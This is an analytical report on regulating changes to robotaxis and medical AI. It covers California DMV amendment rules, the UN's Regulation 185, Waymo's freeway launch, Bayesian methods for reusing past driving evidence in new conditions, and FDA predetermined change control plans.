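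The DMV then has 30 business days to say whether the application is complete and another 30 to ask for corrections. It approves the change if the company convinces it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The rules don't define an unreasonable risk, so although California uses a fixed list to decide which changes to review, the outcome of each review depends on judgement.

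### Why 25,000 miles?

Companies applying for an amendment can get credit for their earlier evidence. A light-vehicle company has to drive half as many miles as it would for a first permit, and a heavy-vehicle company a quarter as many, but a company with low-speed shuttles gets no reduction. The mileage doesn't depend on what the company wants to change, so a robotaxi company has to drive 25,000 miles whether it wants to start work an hour earlier or drive in snow for the first time.

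No single number seems right for both changes. In the United States, about one person dies on the road for every 80 million miles driven, so 25,000 miles is far too short a distance to measure the risk of death under either change. Large companies can also cover that distance easily. A company with 25 test cars that each drive 200 miles a day would finish in five days, while a company with two such cars would need about two months.

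The mileage makes more sense as a minimum requirement. To meet it, a company has to try the change on real roads, where it may discover common problems that its engineers did not think to simulate. An official can also check the figure without understanding the software. The California DMV statement supports this reading. In it, the department says it will assess a system's ability to operate in its ODD through the safety case, operating data submitted with the application and then monthly or quarterly, and requests for information about incidents.

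California used to make test companies report every "disengagement", meaning every time a vehicle left autonomous mode. According to the same statement, the DMV dropped these reports because they included routine and precautionary interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably. Counting total miles has a similar weakness, because a mile on an empty road at noon counts as much as a mile through roadworks at night.

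Requiring miles "throughout" the intended ODD helps, but the rule sets no minimum for the new part. Suppose a company with a permit for city streets wants to add freeways. Its intended ODD now includes both, so it could drive 24,000 miles on streets and 1,000 on freeways and argue that it had met the requirement. The DMV could ask for more data, but a minimum mileage for the added roads would be simpler.

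### Gaps in the list

The old rule required approval for speed limit increases of more than 15 mph but did not specify the starting point for measuring an increase. A company could have raised its limit by 10 mph twice and argued that neither increase needed approval. The 2026 rule measures increases from the limit in the approved permit. If that limit is 35 mph, the company can raise it to 45 mph without an amendment, but a further increase to 55 mph would require one because it would be 20 mph above the permitted limit.

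A company can still add 15 mph without new approval. Braking distance and collision energy rise roughly with the square of speed, so going from 25 to 40 mph multiplies them by about 2.6, while going from 65 to 80 mph multiplies them by 1.5. The rule is therefore most lenient on slow streets, which have the most pedestrians. A limit based on collision energy would avoid this. For example, if the DMV required approval for any increase of more than a quarter in that energy, a company could add about 3 mph at 25 mph and nearly 8 mph at 65 mph without it.

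The rule on hours may be too broad. It applies to any modification, so a company that wanted to end service at midnight would seem to need an amendment and 25,000 test miles, even though the change shrinks the operating envelope. In practice, the company could probably stop running cars at midnight without amending its permit, since the permit doesn't require it to operate at night.

#### Retrained software

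A company can retrain the network that detects pedestrians and install it in every car without an amendment. The California DMV's rules on applications require each company to certify that it will make updates available at least annually or as necessary to improve safety, and that it has a process for updating its maps continually. Requiring approval for every update would delay urgent repairs.

Retraining the network does not by itself move the safety boundary, because the car still drives on the same roads with the same powers and safeguards. But the tests in the safety case were run on the old network, so retraining may invalidate the evidence behind the approval. A new network can detect pedestrians better on average and still miss some that the old one would have detected, such as people in wheelchairs.

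The DMV has some indirect control over such updates. According to its statement of reasons, manufacturers must refine the safety case throughout the system's life. The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys autonomous functions it didn't disclose in its application. This power probably doesn't apply to a retrained pedestrian detector, because the company has already disclosed that the car detects pedestrians.

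#### Remote assistance

Remote assistants advise a vehicle when its software cannot resolve a situation, and remote drivers can steer it. Both are safeguards, but California DMV rules only require a company to notify the department of "any changes to remote assistants or remote drivers" within 10 business days. That phrase ends a sentence about names, addresses and telephone numbers, so it is unclear whether a company must even report a cut in staffing.

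Such a cut can matter a great deal. Suppose that each car asks for help twice an hour, at random times, and that an average request takes one minute. An assistant responsible for 15 cars is busy half the time. With 25 cars, the assistant is busy five-sixths of the time. A standard formula for queues gives the average wait:

average wait = average length of a request × share of time busy ÷ share of time free

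With one assistant, the wait is 1 minute for 15 cars and 5 minutes for 25, and with 30 cars the queue grows without limit. Sharing requests among many assistants can reduce these waits, but they still grow slowly at first and then very quickly as cars are added. A stopped car may be blocking a lane or an ambulance while it waits.

Other rules set minimum standards. Remote staff must meet training and qualification requirements. Since July 2026, operators of light driverless vehicles have also had to certify that staff answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The 30-second rule does not limit how long a car waits for help when no emergency official has called.

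### The United Nations approach

UN Regulation No. 185 relies much more on judgement. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted the text at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026. The regulation will come into force six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

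Countries in the agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States is not one of them, so the regulation will not apply to robotaxis in California. WP.29 has also prepared a parallel text, called a global technical regulation, for countries outside the agreement.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the two texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with a pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the parallel text, adds that manufacturers must describe the ODD and show that they validated the system for its intended scope. Once the vehicles are in use, manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities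 and use the findings to refine their account of the hazards.

Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer reports any change to the details recorded in a vehicle's approval to the national authority that granted it. The authority then decides whether to revise or extend the approval or to require a new one. For software, the existing UN Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to work out whether an update affects an approved system. The authority therefore depends on the manufacturer's first judgement of whether an update matters.

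The drafters have struggled to say when a new place needs a new safety argument. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a December 2025 proposal from SAE to clarify what happens to the safety case when the area of operation changes. In April 2026 WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, suggested changes to the wording on behaviours and ODD in safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) says the existing wording referred to "no new behaviours or traffic flows". WMG wanted it also to refer to traffic density and types of moving object.

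The UN proposal suggests a test based on what the vehicle will encounter. A robotaxi might move to a neighbouring suburb with similar traffic under its existing safety case, but a city with trams would need more work because trams are a new type of moving object. California treats the two moves alike because both take the vehicle into a different geographic area. The UN approach seems better if someone has checked the suburb properly. HORIBA MIRA's strict rule on new routes, described earlier, is based on the view that nobody can do this reliably without driving there.

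Countries recognise each other's approvals, so one authority's judgement affects many countries. In reply to a Swiss delegate's question at a January 2026 meeting, the British delegate said that the regulation's requirements for competent authorities applied only to the authority that grants an approval, not to countries that receive it. A manufacturer might therefore look for a lenient authority if authorities interpret the regulation differently. For WP.29's November 2026 session, GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document meant to make their interpretations consistent.

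A Dutch proposal for an October 2026 meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would give manufacturers even more responsibility for software. Regulators would regulate vehicle AI through the manufacturer's own processes, including change control, so updated models would not need re-approval. California does not require re-approval for updated models either, but under the Dutch plan regulators would at least look at how the company decides that an update is safe.

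### Waymo's move onto freeways

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began carrying its own employees on Phoenix freeways without a driver in January 2024. That March, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services separately from the DMV, allowed Waymo to offer driverless rides in Los Angeles and on the San Francisco Peninsula, including on freeways at up to 65 mph. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025.

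Waymo's move onto freeways needed an amended DMV permit even under the 2018 list, because a freeway is a new type of road. Under the 2026 rules, Waymo would also need an updated safety case and 25,000 test miles. The light-vehicle rule counts only miles driven under a California testing permit, so Waymo's freeway miles in Phoenix would not count toward the minimum. Those miles could still be better evidence about freeway driving than miles on San Francisco streets.

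The UN approach would probably also lead to a new assessment, because joining fast traffic and changing lanes at 65 mph are new behaviours and stopping is more dangerous. A robotaxi that cannot interpret its surroundings on a quiet street can often stop where it is. On a freeway at 65 mph, the car behind travels about 29 metres every second, so stopping in the lane may cause a crash. A reviewer should therefore closely examine the claim that the vehicle can reach a safe place after a failure. California asks for a description of how the vehicle would do this, but serious failures may be too rare to appear in 25,000 miles.

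Waymo said it had prepared for the launch by driving on public roads, testing on closed courses and running simulations. Its best-known published comparison with human drivers covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, but those miles were on ordinary streets, so it gave the public little direct evidence about freeways.

About 20 months passed between the commission's approval and the public launch. During that time, Waymo tested the service on its own employees, which the DMV's list didn't require, and almost certainly updated its software many times. An approval can therefore be up to date on the roads and speeds it allows but rest on evidence from an older version of the driving software.

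Waymo's incident record supports arguments both for and against requiring approval of software updates. In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 vehicles after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 because they could pass stopped school buses. It repaired both faults with software, and a long approval process would have kept the faulty versions on the road longer. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported more school-bus violations after Waymo issued a first fix, so a company's own confidence in an update is not enough. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation.

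None of these events took place on a freeway. They provide little evidence about whether the freeway service is safe, because calculating an incident rate requires both the number of incidents and the number of freeway miles. They show that serious problems can arise without any of the seven listed changes. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can respond by restricting where or when a company operates, requiring a person on board, or immediately suspending vehicles whose driving system is under an open NHTSA recall.

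### Fixed lists or judgement?

With a list, a company knows in advance which changes need approval. Inside Global Tech advises manufacturers to allow time for approval in their plans, and they can do this only if they know which changes will cause a delay. A list is also easy to enforce, because the DMV doesn't need to prove that a move was dangerous if a robotaxi appears in a city that is not on its permit.

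The 737 MAX gives another reason to prefer a list. Boeing had a commercial interest in deciding that the extended MCAS needed no new safety assessment. A rule requiring a new assessment whenever a function gained more power over the flight controls would have left Boeing less room to make this mistake.

Whoever lists the changes that need a new approval has to predict which ones will matter. California's list includes days and hours but omits the number of cars per remote assistant, which could have a larger effect on safety. Companies can also keep a change just within the limit, for example by raising the speed by exactly 15 mph if only larger increases need approval. A regulator that judges each change individually can cover unlisted changes and require more evidence for riskier ones, but only if the company reports the change and the regulator has enough skilled staff to assess it.

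The California DMV had planned to make heavy-vehicle companies list every route and local road they would use. According to its statement, it dropped the plan after companies objected that the lists would be burdensome to maintain as they expanded, and chose to rely on safety cases, operating data and requests for information instead. It kept a general ban on heavy vehicles using local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, with exceptions for direct routes to places such as depots and fuelling stations.

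California would do better to keep its list and add an eighth item for any other change that makes a claim or assumption in the safety case false. This would cover a large cut in remote staff. It would also cover a retrained network if the company's tests showed it had become worse at something the safety case relied on. Routine updates could go ahead as they do now. Companies would still decide first whether a change qualified, so the DMV would need to inspect some of the changes they had decided not to report.

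## How much past driving evidence counts in new conditions

California asks for 25,000 test miles for most robotaxi amendments, whatever the change. Statisticians can instead calculate how much testing a particular safety claim needs, and how much of a company's earlier driving can count towards that testing. The calculations below mostly use scenarios rather than miles. A scenario is a short episode of driving, such as a left turn across traffic, that a vehicle either handles safely or fails.

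### How many clean scenarios are enough?

Suppose a company wants to show that its vehicle fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of completing n scenarios without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A vehicle that fails exactly once in 1,000 scenarios has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 of them cleanly, so a clean run of that length proves little. Its chance of completing 2,995 cleanly is only 5 percent. To find the number of clean scenarios needed for a confidence level C, set the chance equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

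n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 2,995 failure-free tests for 95 percent confidence and about 4,600 for 99 percent. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes a real test of this size. Engineers put the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

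Rarer failures need proportionally more testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that its fatality rate was as low as a human driver's. By the same formula, 25,000 miles without a failure support a claim of at most about one failure per 8,300 miles.

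The 95 percent means that a vehicle with a failure rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It is not the probability that the vehicle is safe. The test is also hard for good vehicles to pass. To have a 90 percent chance of completing 2,995 scenarios without a failure, a vehicle must fail only about once in 28,000 scenarios.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

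- **The scenarios are independent.** A hundred passes through one junction on one afternoon are not a hundred separate tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) works on relaxing this assumption.
- **The system stays the same.** A software update breaks this assumption.
- **The mix of conditions stays the same.** The test must contain rain, darkness and heavy traffic as often as real operation does.
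- **Someone notices every failure.** *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* makes this assumption explicit. A near miss that nobody recorded would count as a clean scenario.

If a failure does occur, engineers of critical systems usually fix the fault and start counting again from zero.

### The same vehicle in a different mix of conditions

Suppose a vehicle fails in 1 in 10,000 ordinary scenarios and 1 in 100 adverse ones, such as heavy rain at night. Its overall failure rate depends on how often it encounters each kind.

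| | 9% adverse | 14% adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Failures from ordinary scenarios | 0.91 × 0.0001 = 0.000091 | 0.86 × 0.0001 = 0.000086 |
| Failures from adverse scenarios | 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009 | 0.14 × 0.01 = 0.0014 |
| Overall failure rate | 0.00099 | 0.00149 |

The vehicle meets the limit of 0.001 in the first city and exceeds it by half in the second, although the vehicle has not changed.

Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how far to discount old tests when the mix of conditions changes. They find the type of condition whose share has grown by the largest factor and divide the number of old tests by that factor. Here the adverse share has grown by a factor of 14/9, or about 1.56. The 2,995 old scenarios therefore count as about 1,925, and the company can claim only that the vehicle fails in fewer than about 1 in 640 scenarios.

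The company could restore the original claim by running another 1,070 scenarios in the new mix. But it is short only of adverse scenarios. About 270 of the original 2,995 were adverse, and by Bishop and Povyakalo's method, another 150 clean adverse scenarios would be enough.

The method gives a much higher upper bound on the failure rate when the new conditions include some that the vehicle has never met. Suppose 2 percent of scenarios in the new city involve snow and the company has never tested in snow. The old tests don't rule out that the vehicle fails every time it snows. However much more the company tests on dry roads, it can't claim an overall failure rate below 2 percent, which is 20 times the limit.

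### Full reuse, full discard and weighted reuse

A company that moves a vehicle to new conditions could count all of its earlier driving, none of it or some of it.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, lets engineers use a record of past operation, often called "proven in use" evidence, only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict. They accept that a small change can radically reduce reliability but argue that it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. Discarding it is an especially serious loss when the safety target is so demanding that no company can collect enough evidence anyway.

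The Ariane 5 failure supports the strict view that old evidence should not count in new conditions, because the guidance unit's record on Ariane 4 was not evidence of how it would perform on the new trajectory. A rule that discards old evidence is also hard for a company to exploit, because the company can't negotiate how much that evidence counts.

At the other extreme, some regulators accept a new system if its maker shows that it is no worse than an existing one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. French law requires a change to a railway to leave it "globally at least equivalent" in safety, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Neither principle specifies how sure the assessor has to be, or how much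 of the old system's record carries over.

Full reuse is justified only if the assessor is certain that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. Zhao and colleagues showed that clean miles from the old conditions can then be added to clean miles from the new ones. Most real cases fall between full reuse and no reuse, so the assessor counts the old miles at a reduced weight. That weight could come from a rule of thumb, such as California's partial credit for heavy vehicles' out-of-state miles, or from a calculation.

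### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it as results come in. Nobody can really justify a complete prior for a robotaxi. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, so a prior chosen for convenience can make an unsafe vehicle look safe.

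In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor only has to state a few beliefs that they can defend. A mathematician then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim.

For example, an assessor might be 80 percent confident, before any road test, that a vehicle meets a design goal of 1 failure in 10,000 scenarios. The company wants to claim a rate of no more than 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 80 percent exactly at the design goal and the other 20 percent just above the limit, because a clean run does least to rule out a vehicle that is only slightly too dangerous. After n clean scenarios:

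confidence = 0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

This gives 0.827 after 200 clean scenarios and reaches 0.95 after about 1,730. That is fewer than the 2,995 from the simpler formula because the assessor's earlier belief also contributes to the result.

The test miles required fall when an assessor starts with a strong belief that the car is safe and rise when that belief is weak. In Zhao and colleagues' fatality example, an assessor who is 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a fatality, instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10 percent confident needs 476 million. A company therefore has a strong incentive to argue for high initial confidence, and a regulator would have to check the evidence for it as carefully as the test results.

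### From a replaced system to a new city

Littlewood and colleagues first applied the method to a change. They considered a new program that an assessor believes, with some confidence, is no worse than the one it replaces. Even a little doubt can greatly raise the new program's expected failure rate. Suppose the old program is known to fail once in 10,000 uses and the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new one is no worse. If the assessor sets no limit on how bad the new one could otherwise be, the worst case is a 1 percent chance that it always fails. Its expected failure rate is then about 1 percent, a hundred times the old program's.

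Littlewood and colleagues also warned that using the old program's track record as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new program is certainly no worse. For example, an old program might either be perfect or fail every time, with equal probability. One clean test would prove it perfect. The new program might either be perfect or fail once in 1,000 times, which is never worse than the old one, but one clean test would give almost no evidence of which it was.

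Zhao and colleagues then moved an unchanged vehicle from City A to City B. The vehicle has driven 69 million clean miles in City A, enough for 95 percent confidence that it is as safe as a human driver there. The number of clean miles it needs in City B depends on how confident the assessor is that City B is no worse:

| Confidence that City B is no worse | Clean miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
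| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

In the last row, despite its record in City A, the company needs more miles in City B than it needed in City A. This is because the assessor started with a belief about the design goal in City A but stated none for City B. Salako and colleagues later let the assessor state a belief about the design goal in both cities.

### The Warwick example

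Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied this approach to one vehicle in one city at different times of year. The three researchers work at WMG, the University of Warwick group mentioned earlier. The old conditions are autumn and winter, when 14 percent of scenarios are adverse, and the new ones are spring and summer, when 9 percent are. The assessor states three beliefs, which act as constraints on the prior:

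1. With 80 percent confidence, the failure rate in the old conditions is at most 0.0001.
2. With 80 percent confidence, the failure rate in the new conditions is at most 0.0001.
3. With 90 percent confidence, the failure rate in the new conditions is no higher than in the old ones.

The researchers then search all priors that meet these constraints for the one that gives the lowest confidence that the new failure rate is at most 0.001. With 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions and none in the old, they report a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 0.899. They estimate that 1,000 scenarios from the old conditions can replace about 120 from the new conditions.

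The paper omits its proof and refers readers to similar ones in earlier work. That earlier work gives lower figures. Salako and colleagues had already derived a worst prior for the same three constraints. With the Warwick numbers, it divides the probability among four possibilities:

| Probability | Failure rate in old conditions | Failure rate in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
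| 0.1 | Just above 0.001 | Just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1 (always fails) | 0.0001 |

This prior satisfies all three constraints. The first and third rows add up to the 80 percent for the old conditions, the first and fourth add up to the 80 percent for the new ones, and only the third row has the new conditions worse than the old. With 200 clean new scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of 0.827 with no old driving and 0.847 with 1,000 clean old scenarios.

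A guaranteed minimum can't be higher than the result from any prior the constraints allow. The published 0.844 and 0.899 therefore seem too high, unless the researchers used an unstated assumption. This matters because they present the result as suitable for arguments to regulators. The rate at which old scenarios replace new ones is more reliable. Under the 2021 formula, 1,000 old scenarios replace about 160 new ones, which is not far from 120. At either rate, a clean scenario from the old conditions counts for much less than one from the new conditions, even though the assessor thinks the new conditions are probably easier.

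### When more clean driving lowers confidence

Strangely, the 2021 formula can also lower confidence when the company adds clean scenarios from the old conditions. With the same 200 scenarios from the new conditions, confidence peaks at about 0.858 after 2,200 old scenarios and then falls. After 10,000 it is 0.755, lower than with no old scenarios.

This happens because of the third row of the table, where the vehicle never fails in the old conditions but is slightly too dangerous in the new ones. As the clean record grows, a failure rate of zero in the old conditions becomes more plausible than a rate of 0.0001, so the third row gains probability at the expense of the first. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes a very safe record in one place is a bad sign for another. But the three stated beliefs do not rule out that possibility, and the method assumes the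 worst about anything the assessor has left open.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, removed the problem with a stronger belief, which they call "unconditional improvement". The assessor must be, say, 90 percent confident that the new situation is no worse, whatever the true failure rate in the old one. More clean driving in the old conditions then never counts against the new ones. They proved what happens as the amount of old driving grows without limit:

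confidence = 0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

Here n is the number of clean new scenarios. With the Warwick figures, a very long clean record would give a confidence of 0.9 before any new testing, and confidence would reach 0.95 after about 830 new scenarios instead of 1,730. The record could replace no more than about 900 new scenarios, because the remaining 10 percent is doubt about the comparison between the two situations, which driving in only one of them cannot resolve.

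Believing that a vehicle is at least as safe after a change, however safe it was before, requires a strong reason. The clearest example of such a reason is the addition of an independent safety monitor. Barring design errors, the vehicle can then fail only in situations where it would also have failed without the monitor. The argument is rarely this simple for a change of season or city.

### Harder conditions

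The Warwick method assumes that the new conditions are probably no worse than the old ones. Most companies want to expand into harder conditions, from day to night, from dry weather to snow or from streets to freeways. An assessor might then be only 50 percent confident that the new conditions are no worse. With the other Warwick figures unchanged, the 2021 formulas give a confidence of 0.765 for 1,000 old and 200 new clean scenarios, but 0.827 for the 200 new scenarios alone. The old driving adds nothing useful here, so the company would do better to test in the new conditions.

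Conditions that seem easier can still be less safe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support their 90 percent figure by pointing out that adverse scenarios are less common in summer. But the adverse scenarios that do occur in summer might be harder. They might involve low sun shining into the cameras, for example, while those in winter might mostly involve rain. In the earlier example, the vehicle failed in 1 percent of adverse scenarios. If it failed in 2 percent of the summer ones, its overall failure rate would be 0.00189 in summer, compared with 0.00149 in winter, even though adverse scenarios are less common in summer. The overall rate would be higher in summer than in winter if the vehicle failed in more than about 1.55 percent of summer's adverse scenarios.

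Salako and colleagues had already stated that a lower share of difficult scenarios makes a system safer only if the failure rate within each type of scenario stays the same. Bishop and Povyakalo's discount relies on the same condition. An engineer can make the condition more plausible by dividing scenarios more finely, for example by separating rain from glare, but there are then fewer tests of each type.

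### Comparing the old and new mixes

To apply any of these methods, an assessor has to know how often each type of scenario occurs in the new conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare a set of test scenarios with the roads where a vehicle will drive. One of its measures, total variation distance, takes the gap between each scenario type's share of the test set and its share on the roads, adds up the gaps and halves the total. It is 0 if the mixes match and 1 if they have nothing in common. Because nobody knows the exact mix on the roads, the result is a range instead of a single figure.

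The distance between a test set with 9 percent adverse scenarios and a city with 14 percent is 0.05. It would be the same if the figures were swapped, so an assessor can't tell from it whether the new conditions are harder. The Warwick researchers hope to use the distance to set the confidence that conditions are no worse, but they would need to add information about how difficult each type of scenario is.

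Their demonstration is also less reassuring than it looks. They built a set of 1,600 artificial scenarios, deliberately including extra bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic, and found a distance of less than 0.005 from the estimated mix on the roads. But they appear to have also used these scenarios as their observations of the roads, which would make the two mixes match almost automatically. The published figures imply a distance of about 0.37 from the mix they originally assumed for the roads. An assessor would need separate observations of the new roads, such as traffic counts and weather records.

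### Changing the vehicle at the same time

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao leave changes to the system itself for later work, but companies often update their software while they expand into new conditions. The earlier formulas can in principle cover both changes at once, since they compare one combination of vehicle and conditions with another. However, it is hard to justify a single figure for the confidence that the new combination is no worse. An update might improve the vehicle on city streets and make it worse on freeways, and the company would have little freeway driving data to detect this.

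Giving past driving evidence partial weight still seems better than counting all of it or none of it, provided that the weight comes from a comparison of the actual conditions and the company tests any new type of condition directly. Counting all of it would let a company drive in snow based on its record in sunshine, while counting none would make the company repeat thousands of ordinary scenarios when 150 adverse ones could fill the gap. These calculations apply only to counts of clean driving, and engineers have to trace other evidence, such as design analyses, through the safety case.

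A company can also limit the harm from a mistake while it collects new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys vehicles in stages and uses the safe operation so far to predict how likely the next stage is to pass without a failure. If a company starts with 20 cars instead of 2,000, it can expect a hundredth as many failures in the first month, but it also collects evidence a hundred times more slowly. At 50 scenarios per car per day, 20 cars would still complete 2,995 scenarios in three days, but they would need years to gather useful evidence about fatal crashes.

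## Medical AI: changes approved in advance

A US company that makes medical AI can get approval for a change before building it, whereas robotaxi companies in California apply when they are ready to make the change. When the medical AI company first applies to sell a device, it can include a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the plan along with the device, the company can later make those changes without applying again.

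The FDA suggested such plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA published its guidance on writing them, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In both versions, the FDA asks for three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The examples below come from the 2024 version.

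Under U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a change that is consistent with an approved plan needs no new application. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, which seems to stop a company from selling a dangerous device on a promise to fix it later. The agency may also set performance requirements for changes made under the plan and require the company to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended.

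### The three parts of a plan

The first part of the plan lists the planned modifications. The FDA wants only a limited number, each specific enough to test. "Improve the model" would be too vague, but "Retrain the model on new scans from the same type of machine, to raise sensitivity from 85 to 90 percent" might be acceptable. (Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the device identifies.) A plan can also cover new inputs, such as a patient's age, and additional compatible hardware. The company should state how often it expects to update the device, whether software will install the updates automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. If the model adapts to each hospital, the company should explain which local conditions justify this.

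The second part, the modification protocol, covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The company explains how it will collect new data and keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
- **Retraining.** It identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
- **Performance.** It sets the tests and the pass marks in advance, and compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version.
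- **Updates.** It explains how it will install the new version, tell users about it and monitor it in use.

If a new version fails its tests, the company must record the failure and must not release that change. It may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

The FDA also asks companies that reuse test data how they will avoid biased results. Suppose a company tests 20 retrained models that are no better than the original, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The company could then release a model with a valid test report even though it is no better than the original.

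The third part is the impact assessment. The company compares the device with and without each modification, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how its tests control the risks. It also has to consider how the modifications affect one another and their combined effect. This resembles the impact analysis of a safety case, except that the company does it before the changes exist.

### A worked example: skin lesions

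One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is software that measures features of skin lesions in photographs, such as their colour and growth, to help a primary-care clinician reach a diagnosis. The company validated the software with one camera. The company's plan allows it to add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, provided the software still performs well enough on them.

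The company then considers three changes:

1. It tests the software on two new smartphones that meet the camera specification, and finds that it performs as well as before. The company updates the labelling, tells users and records the change. It doesn't need a new submission.
2. It wants to use images from a thermographic camera, which records heat. The plan doesn't mention this technology, so the company needs a new submission.
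3. It wants to sell a version directly to patients, which would tell them whether to see a dermatologist. This also needs a new submission, because the change brings many risks that the plan did not consider.

The first two changes both extend the operating envelope to new equipment. They differ because the company had declared a limit for ordinary cameras in advance and the FDA had reviewed it. The Ariane inquiry recommended declaring such limits for rocket equipment.

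The third change removes a human check, so nobody catches the malignant lesions that the software misses but a clinician would have noticed. Patients may also take worse photographs than clinicians do, which would make the software miss more malignant lesions.

### When a change falls outside the plan

A company with an approved plan has to check whether a change is on the list and whether it followed the protocol. If both are true, it can go ahead.

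If the change isn't on the list, the ordinary rules apply. For most devices, the company must make a new submission to the FDA for a major change in intended use or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It only has to keep records of lesser changes. The company is the first to judge which kind of change it is making, as Boeing was with MCAS, although the FDA encourages companies to discuss doubtful cases.

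If the change is on the list but the company did not follow the protocol, it will probably need a new submission even if the results look good. In another of the FDA's examples, software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows the company to retrain it for patients with a particular condition. The company does so but has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the correct answer) from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission. This requirement prevents a company from looking at its results and then choosing the standard that makes them look best, though it may seem harsh if the new standard is just as good.

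A company that releases a significant change outside its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device. It also can't widen the plan on its own, because the FDA expects most changes to the plan to need a new submission.

### Intended use, patients and automation

A plan can't change a device's intended use. The FDA also generally expects the device to stay within its *indications for use*, which describe the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. Narrow exceptions exist, such as naming an additional compatible device. A company can use a plan to improve performance for a subgroup of the approved patients, but not to extend the device to other patients.

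The FDA's other examples show how it applies these limits:

| Device | Change under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity kept within an agreed margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Ultrasound software that highlights abnormalities in the shoulder | Better detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in some of the children it already covers |
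| X-ray software that flags misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity and more compatible X-ray machines | Flagging collapsed lungs as well |
| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug | Faster detection without an unacceptable loss of accuracy | Use on patients outside the approved population, or with a different dose of the drug |

In the feeding-tube example, the company trains the collapsed-lung function on the same images, and the new function is as accurate as the original. The company still needs a new submission because accuracy doesn't show what happens when radiologists start to rely on the new function. The shoulder example is stricter because the device already covers these children, and the company's only mistake was leaving the change out of the plan.

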